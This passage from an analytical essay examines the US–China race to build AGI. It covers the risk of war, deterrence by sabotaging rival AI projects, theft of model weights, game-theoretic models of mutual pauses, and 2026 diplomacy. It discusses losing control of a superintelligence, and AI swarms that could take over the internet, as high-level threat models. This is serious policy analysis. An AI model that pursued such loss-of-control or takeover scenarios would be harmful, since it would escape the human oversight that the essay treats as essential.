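A rival's victory would also be less frightening if no country could dominate the rest. Mateusz observes that being much stronger than an opponent often isn't enough to win, as in the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. An AI advantage over China would have to be far larger than the American advantage in any of those wars for the United States to impose its will without unacceptable losses. Otherwise, a race could end in a standoff between two heavily armed sides, like the Cold War but with better weapons.

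This argument weakens the reasons both to fear China and to hope for an American victory. If the first country to build AGI gains only a temporary lead, coming second is closer to the case in the top row of the table, where hardly any extra risk is worth taking.

### Could racing start a war?

War is the danger that supporters of racing have the most trouble answering, because it follows from their own beliefs. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate every rival, the rival has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

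- China doesn't understand what superintelligence could do. But then China isn't racing to build it, and the United States doesn't need to race either.
- The United States keeps its progress secret. That would be very difficult for a project with huge data centres, enormous power use and thousands of staff.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

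A rival might still decide not to attack. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But they add that the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when it feared a shift in the balance of power. An attack would become more likely if the rival could see that AI was already improving itself very quickly.

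A race could also cause a war by accident. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so each side may overestimate its chances. Each may let machines make more military decisions to keep up with a faster opponent, which would leave people less time to stop a crisis.

### The argument that speed brings stability

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in their essay collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, about whether speed is dangerous at all. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states don't know what their rivals have or intend. Similar uncertainty contributed to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. A shorter period of uncertainty would give governments less time to make a terrible mistake. AGI could then help prevent wars, for example by forecasting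 how a rival would react to a blockade.

Kreps wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure. Unlike a secret national project to win the race, this would require them to share enough information, such as test results and how much compute they use, for others to follow their progress. Competition makes this openness harder, because a country that reveals its methods helps its rival catch up. Kreps acknowledges that a government hoping for a temporary advantage might refuse.

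The argument also depends on how long the uncertain period would otherwise last. Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years. If it arrives within a decade, as many people now expect, the period will be fairly short anyway, so speeding up will cut less time from it.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the same collection that the pace of competition is the problem, because it leads companies to neglect safety and security. Both dangers are real, and Kreps's solution reduces one by making the other worse. Publishing more about AI progress without speeding it up would reduce uncertainty and avoid that tradeoff.

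### Could the winner use its lead to keep control?

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects a superintelligence to provide a decisive advantage should consider the risk of losing control of it unusually high, though they take no position themselves on how large the risk is. Rivals could keep up with an AI that improved slowly, so a decisive advantage probably requires one that improves extremely fast. Such fast improvement would also leave engineers the least time to test each new system and replace methods that no longer worked.

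Supporters of racing answer that the leader could pause at that moment, and that its strongest models could help with the safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply in *Against racing to AGI* that many safety methods are useful only if a developer can stop. A test that shows a model is dangerous does little good if competition forces the company to release it anyway. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to study and use each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

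Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable margin for getting safety right, and that the difference between that and a lead of one to two months would really matter. The American lead is now about three months, much closer to the shorter lead.

Rapid self-improvement wouldn't lengthen that margin. If AI progress became ten times faster while the leader stayed three months ahead, its advantage in capability would equal 30 months of progress at the old speed, which might be enough to dominate its rivals. But the leader would still have only three months to make its system safe before a rival built one like it.

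### Have developers spent their leads on safety?

There are a few signs that developers with a lead are more careful, such as OpenAI's long testing of GPT-4. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks. Brundage attributes the change partly to better testing methods and partly to tighter competition. This evidence suggests that companies slow down when they feel safe from competitors, but it doesn't show that anyone has given up a lead to be careful.

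The record of explicit promises is worse. Supporters of racing hope the leader will build an AI that can do safety research. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to do this but never received the compute it was promised. Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model hasn't been seriously tested, and any American company that used the lead over China to slow down on its own would fall behind the other American companies.

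The atomic bomb is the most discouraging precedent. Scientists on the Manhattan Project hurried because they feared a German bomb, but by late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The project continued at full speed, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience. The United States was still at war with Japan, so it had another reason to finish. But a government that reaches the front of an AI race will also have reasons to continue, including profit and military power.

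Aschenbrenner's plan therefore needs a government that wants to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration does, since it has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share human aims. The White House Accord of September 2026 shows more concern than their account suggests, but it lets the companies decide how fast to develop AI.

### How copying and theft shorten a lead

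A developer can lose its lead without slowing down. Distillation already helps followers catch up, and theft is even faster. A spy who copied a model's weights would give a rival the result of years of work at very little cost.

According to *Against racing to AGI*, people generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security. Only a company at level 5 could withstand the most determined attacks by a capable state, and no company could reach that level within a few months. Stealing a model doesn't let the thief catch up fully, because running and improving it takes chips and skill. Chinese developers are short of chips, so theft would help them less than a rival with a good supply.

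Better security also has drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman note that cutting computers off from the internet and watching employees closely could drive away talented researchers, and that concentrating the work in a few secure places would make it easier to attack. They also describe a dilemma for the United States: if a rival's spies can get in, the rival keeps pace, but if they can't, it may conclude that force is the only way to stop the project.

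Safety knowledge is an exception, because the leader may gain by sharing it. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without permission. A country could share methods for controlling AI in the same way without first winning the race, but it would have to choose them carefully, because some would also make the rival's models more useful.

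### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a different way to keep a rival from winning. They argue that states can discourage each other from building superintelligence by threatening to wreck any project that gets close. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. A state would start with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every government expected such a response, none would gain by racing ahead.

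The proposal doesn't require trust, and a threat that worked would slow every side at once. It also gives the trailing country an alternative to racing. But it works only if a rival's project is visible, vulnerable and clearly dangerous, and critics doubt each of these conditions.

*Against racing to AGI* describes several problems with threatening to attack rival AI projects. Cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wartime, and AI could help the leading projects repair their weaknesses. If sabotage stopped working, only missiles would remain, and a government might fire them at a data centre because it misread what was happening inside. Better algorithms would also eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that make easy targets, so the threat could delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently. Each country might also build AI mainly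 to defeat the other, which could encourage the kind of power-seeking that people fear in a superintelligence.

Deterrence also works only if everyone knows the rules. Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear line, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. AI improves gradually, so two governments could sincerely disagree about whether a new model had crossed the line. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that the victim of covert sabotage may not know whom to blame. The victim could then retaliate against the wrong country, or the saboteur could escape punishment.

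Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study, since a race could also lead to nuclear war and they can't tell whether deterrence or a race is more dangerous. The threat makes the most sense as an emergency measure against a project that was clearly about to succeed. As a permanent policy, it would leave the two nuclear powers constantly judging whether to attack each other's computers.

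Some researchers at RAND would rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests that the two countries combine restraint and reassurance with greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to prepare for any outcome instead of trying to win the race or slow it. This would mean making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against new AI-enabled weapons. A country that could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to race or attack. These preparations would protect it much less from a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

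## Can rivals slow down together?

Rivals can slow down together if they agree that the danger is high, can tell whether the other side has really slowed, and trust each other enough to take the risk. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but not to limit the pace of development. What they most clearly lacked was agreement on the danger, because President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax. Difficulty verifying a slowdown and mutual mistrust would probably have been serious obstacles too, but the two governments never got far enough to find out.

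### When each side would stop if the other did

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms developing the same dangerous technology. Each advances at a fixed speed until it decides to stop, and it can't start again. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Any further advance by the leader might cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Using existing technology carries no such risk, so the danger ends once both firms stop.

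Whether a firm keeps going depends on how much another step would add to its profits and how likely that step is to cause a disaster. Suppose another month of work would raise all its future profits by 4%. If the month carries a 2% chance of disaster, the firm gains by going on, whatever its rival does. If the chance is 8%, the firm would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too, because a firm that stopped alone would fall behind and still face the danger from its rival's work.

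If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, both stop by the time the extra danger matches the extra profit, even without a treaty. A firm that stops at that point can count on its rival to follow, because the rival will see the stop and have nothing to gain by continuing.

### Late news and doubtful rivals

In reality, a firm may learn late that its rival has stopped, or suspect that its rival would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that this suspicion is a bigger problem than the delay. With their illustrative numbers, and treating one unit of time as a year, two firms that trust each other's rationality could get stuck in an endless race only if news of a stop took more than 15 years to arrive on average.

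The next table applies their formulas to firms that trust each other very little. Each thinks there is only an 8.3% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Racing carries an 8% chance of disaster each month. The values are in years of current profit.

| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | Stop on an agreed date | Race until news arrives that the rival has stopped | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Never stop |
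|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 12 months | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

Faster detection can undo an agreement to stop. When detection takes 40 months, the agreement can hold, because a firm that waited for proof would spend too long in danger. If the delay falls to 12 months, waiting for proof becomes the better choice for each firm, so neither stops, and disaster is certain in the end.

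If detection takes six months, it is fast enough to help again, and stopping first is slightly better than never stopping because a willing rival would soon follow. This is still a weak guarantee, since the probability that two willing firms race forever could be as high as 90%. That limit would fall to 23% if each firm thought there was a 15% chance that the other was willing.

Firms also need more trust in each other when the danger is lower. With a 40-month delay and a danger of 8% a month, an agreed stop requires each firm to see at least a 7% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the danger were 5% a month, the required chance would be 37%. Two governments that disagree about the danger will therefore also disagree about how much trust they need.

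Fear encourages firms to stop racing only if stopping removes the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider technology that stays dangerous after everyone has stopped developing it. The higher that remaining danger is, the longer the race lasts, because firms that may lose everything anyway have less to protect.

### Three levels of danger

Real developers can slow down a little, or pause and start again, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, allows for this. In the paper's model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research. Firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing no faster than safety research.

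The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety research. In one example, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and the outcome changes when the danger, measured as a rate of disaster, crosses 0.5 and again when it crosses 1.

| Danger | What can last |
|---|---|
| Low (below 0.5) | Only racing |
| Middle (0.5 to 1) | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
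| High (above 1) | Pacing, but not a race in which both firms always go at full speed |

In the middle region, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can make that happen alone. In the paper's example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced, but that is enough to make it race. Even when the danger is high, pacing may come too late, because a leader that is already far ahead of safety research can prefer to keep racing.

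Faster safety research makes cooperation easier. If safety research moved at 90% of the firms' top speed, the cut-offs would drop to 0.1 and 0.2, since the firms would lose little progress by keeping to its pace. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety research makes labs race harder. The results differ because Gan's labs cannot tie their speed to the progress of safety research.

Secret models make pacing harder. A firm that secretly worked at full speed for six months while its rival paced at half speed could gain a lead of three months of full-speed work, about the size of the current American lead over China. If the danger is in the middle region, pacing can last only if secrecy is brief enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten it.

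Faster detection never undermines cooperation in this second model. The firms don't suspect each other of being unable to stop, and a firm that stops first can start again. Governments could probably restart AI development too, so detecting a stop too quickly may be less dangerous in practice than the table of stopping choices suggests.

### Would self-interest be enough for a moratorium?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that two selfish states might both choose to halt work on superintelligence. In their model, each state races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that pauses has none. Winning safely is worth 1, and a loss of control costs both states C. If its rival is pausing, a state should pause too when

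C ≥ (W ÷ risk) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

Here W is how much better it is to win than to come safely second, B is the speed advantage from racing, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. In the main example, racing against a rival that pauses raises an evenly matched state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The next table gives the smallest C at which such a state would pause. The 5% case changes the risk but not the speed advantage.

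| Assumptions | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 15% risk, second place worth nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 15% risk, second place worth 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 5% risk, second place worth nothing | 6.8 | 32 |

In the first row, both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times as bad. In between, they pause together if they trust each other and race if they don't. If one state is far ahead, the leader may instead pause out of fear while the laggard races to overtake it.

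The result depends heavily on the 15% risk estimate. Roussel and colleagues base that estimate on surveys in which 38 to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But those surveys asked about advanced AI in general, not about how much danger racing adds. A state that put the risk at 5% would need to fear losing control about four times as much as one that put it at 15% before it joined a pause.

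As in RAND's model, one overconfident government can spoil a pause. If both governments thought losing control would be three times as bad as winning would be good, a government that put the risk of losing control at 15% would join a mutual pause, but one that put it at 5% would race.

A "pause" in this model is also easier to accept than a real moratorium because one state still eventually wins, without any danger. A long ban on superintelligence would require both states to go without it.

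Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see the danger. They cite open letters and opinion polls from 2023, the first AI safety summit that year, where 28 countries signed a declaration, and the government safety institutes that followed. They also cite President Biden's AI order, which has since been revoked. This is good evidence that the subject became respectable, but it is out of date on the US government's position. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

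### The calls to slow down

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh open their first paper with this exchange because both men described a firm that would stop if its rivals did.

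Amodei went further in a long essay on 12 September, warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He asked for joint safety standards among democracies and negotiations with China, and said that one company acting alone would not be enough. Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him, and Garekar reports that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated that they agreed. More than 1,300 people had signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI.

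Trump refused. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, adding that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He also rejected the warning itself, calling it "a hoax" and saying that robots were not going to take over the world. Jensen Huang of Nvidia likewise dismissed the risks as overblown.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would keep out newer competitors. He wrote that the companies could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models were so frightening. This is a fair challenge, but a company that keeps racing while it asks for a joint slowdown can be sincere. A sensible company would do both in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's second model. Continuing to race does suggest that the executives don't think the danger is high enough to justify stopping alone.

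Chinese leaders were more willing to talk about the danger. Xi Jinping asked for more coordination on AI's security risks at a meeting with Trump in November, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), an account from the state news agency Xinhua. According to the same account, Xi also wanted both countries to make sure that AI "always remains under human control", but he didn't offer to slow down.

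In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard has more reason to race than the leader, so it is surprising that China, which is behind, asked for coordination. Xi may take the danger more seriously than Trump does. But China gave up nothing by asking while Washington was refusing, and a country that is behind would gain from a slowdown that mostly held back the leader.

### What the official talks produced

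American and Chinese officials had met to discuss AI before, in Geneva in May 2024. In 2026 the talks became more frequent.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| September | Officials discuss AI for the first time within their regular trade negotiations |
| 26 September | After a three-day summit in Washington, both governments announce a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI for November |
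| By 11 November | Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, says that a new round of AI talks has begun |
| 16 November | The US government tightens its chip controls again |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agree to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI |

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) covers the earlier discussion within the trade negotiations, quoting China's commerce ministry but giving no details of what the officials said about AI.

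The incident channel is the most practical result. *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says that in November Bessent described the two sides as building direct links to warn each other quickly of a serious AI incident. Such warnings could prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But each side would report on itself, so the channel wouldn't reveal a secret training run. It is also unclear whether the dialogue planned for November ever met formally.

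Only the American side has described the military agreement in any detail. Bessent said that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account doesn't mention a military agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader deal on AI safety, but neither Xinhua's account nor AsiaOne's Reuters report mentions one.

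Even if the military promise holds, it would do little to slow the race, because a country could keep it while building more powerful AI as fast as possible. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. At the same summit, Trump opposed global AI rules, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

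Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip controls and an unfinished tariff deal to test the improved relationship.

### Paris and the United Nations

Other countries tried to agree without them. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

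The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so a slowdown among the signatories would leave out the two leading countries and two of the largest American developers. The shared warnings could still be useful, since OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly and would learn about some of each other's accidents.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Trump had rejected global rules four days earlier. Independent inspectors could help with detection, but Guterres can't make either country admit them.

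### Which condition was missing?

Trump's words fit the low-danger case best. A leader who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to stop, even if he can monitor China well and trusts Xi. His government's behaviour also fits that case. It moved towards reviewing new models after one of them alarmed officials, without waiting for better information about China. Neither that review nor the White House Accord limited the speed of development.

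"Whoever wins AI, wins" could also mean that Trump accepts some of the danger but thinks the prize is worth it. In Roussel and colleagues' formula, a bigger prize has the same effect as a smaller risk, so we can't tell from his refusal alone whether he believes the prize is large or the risk is small.

For the company leaders, being able to detect cheating and trust their rivals mattered more than agreeing on the danger. They said they would slow down if others did, and Amodei worried about enforcement. A government could have helped by making rules for all of them, so the president's view of the danger also blocked the companies' most obvious way to coordinate.

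The history of nuclear testing suggests how problems with detection could affect an agreement between rivals. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union, which had secretly prepared a large series of tests, resumed in September 1961. The United States followed two weeks later. In 1963 the three countries banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections.

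If detection is the main obstacle for AI, we would expect the two governments to be willing to limit things they can count, such as very large data centres, but not research they can't see. We would also expect them to be spending money on ways to check each other's chips. If the obstacle is disagreement about the danger, Washington would reject even a slowdown it could fully verify, and a serious accident would change its mind even without new inspections.

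If the obstacle were distrust instead, each government would admit the danger and accept that inspections worked, but still insist that the other go first. A small sacrifice by one side might then achieve more than better monitoring. For example, a government could use the incident channel to report an accident that the other would never have discovered, giving up a secret to keep its word.
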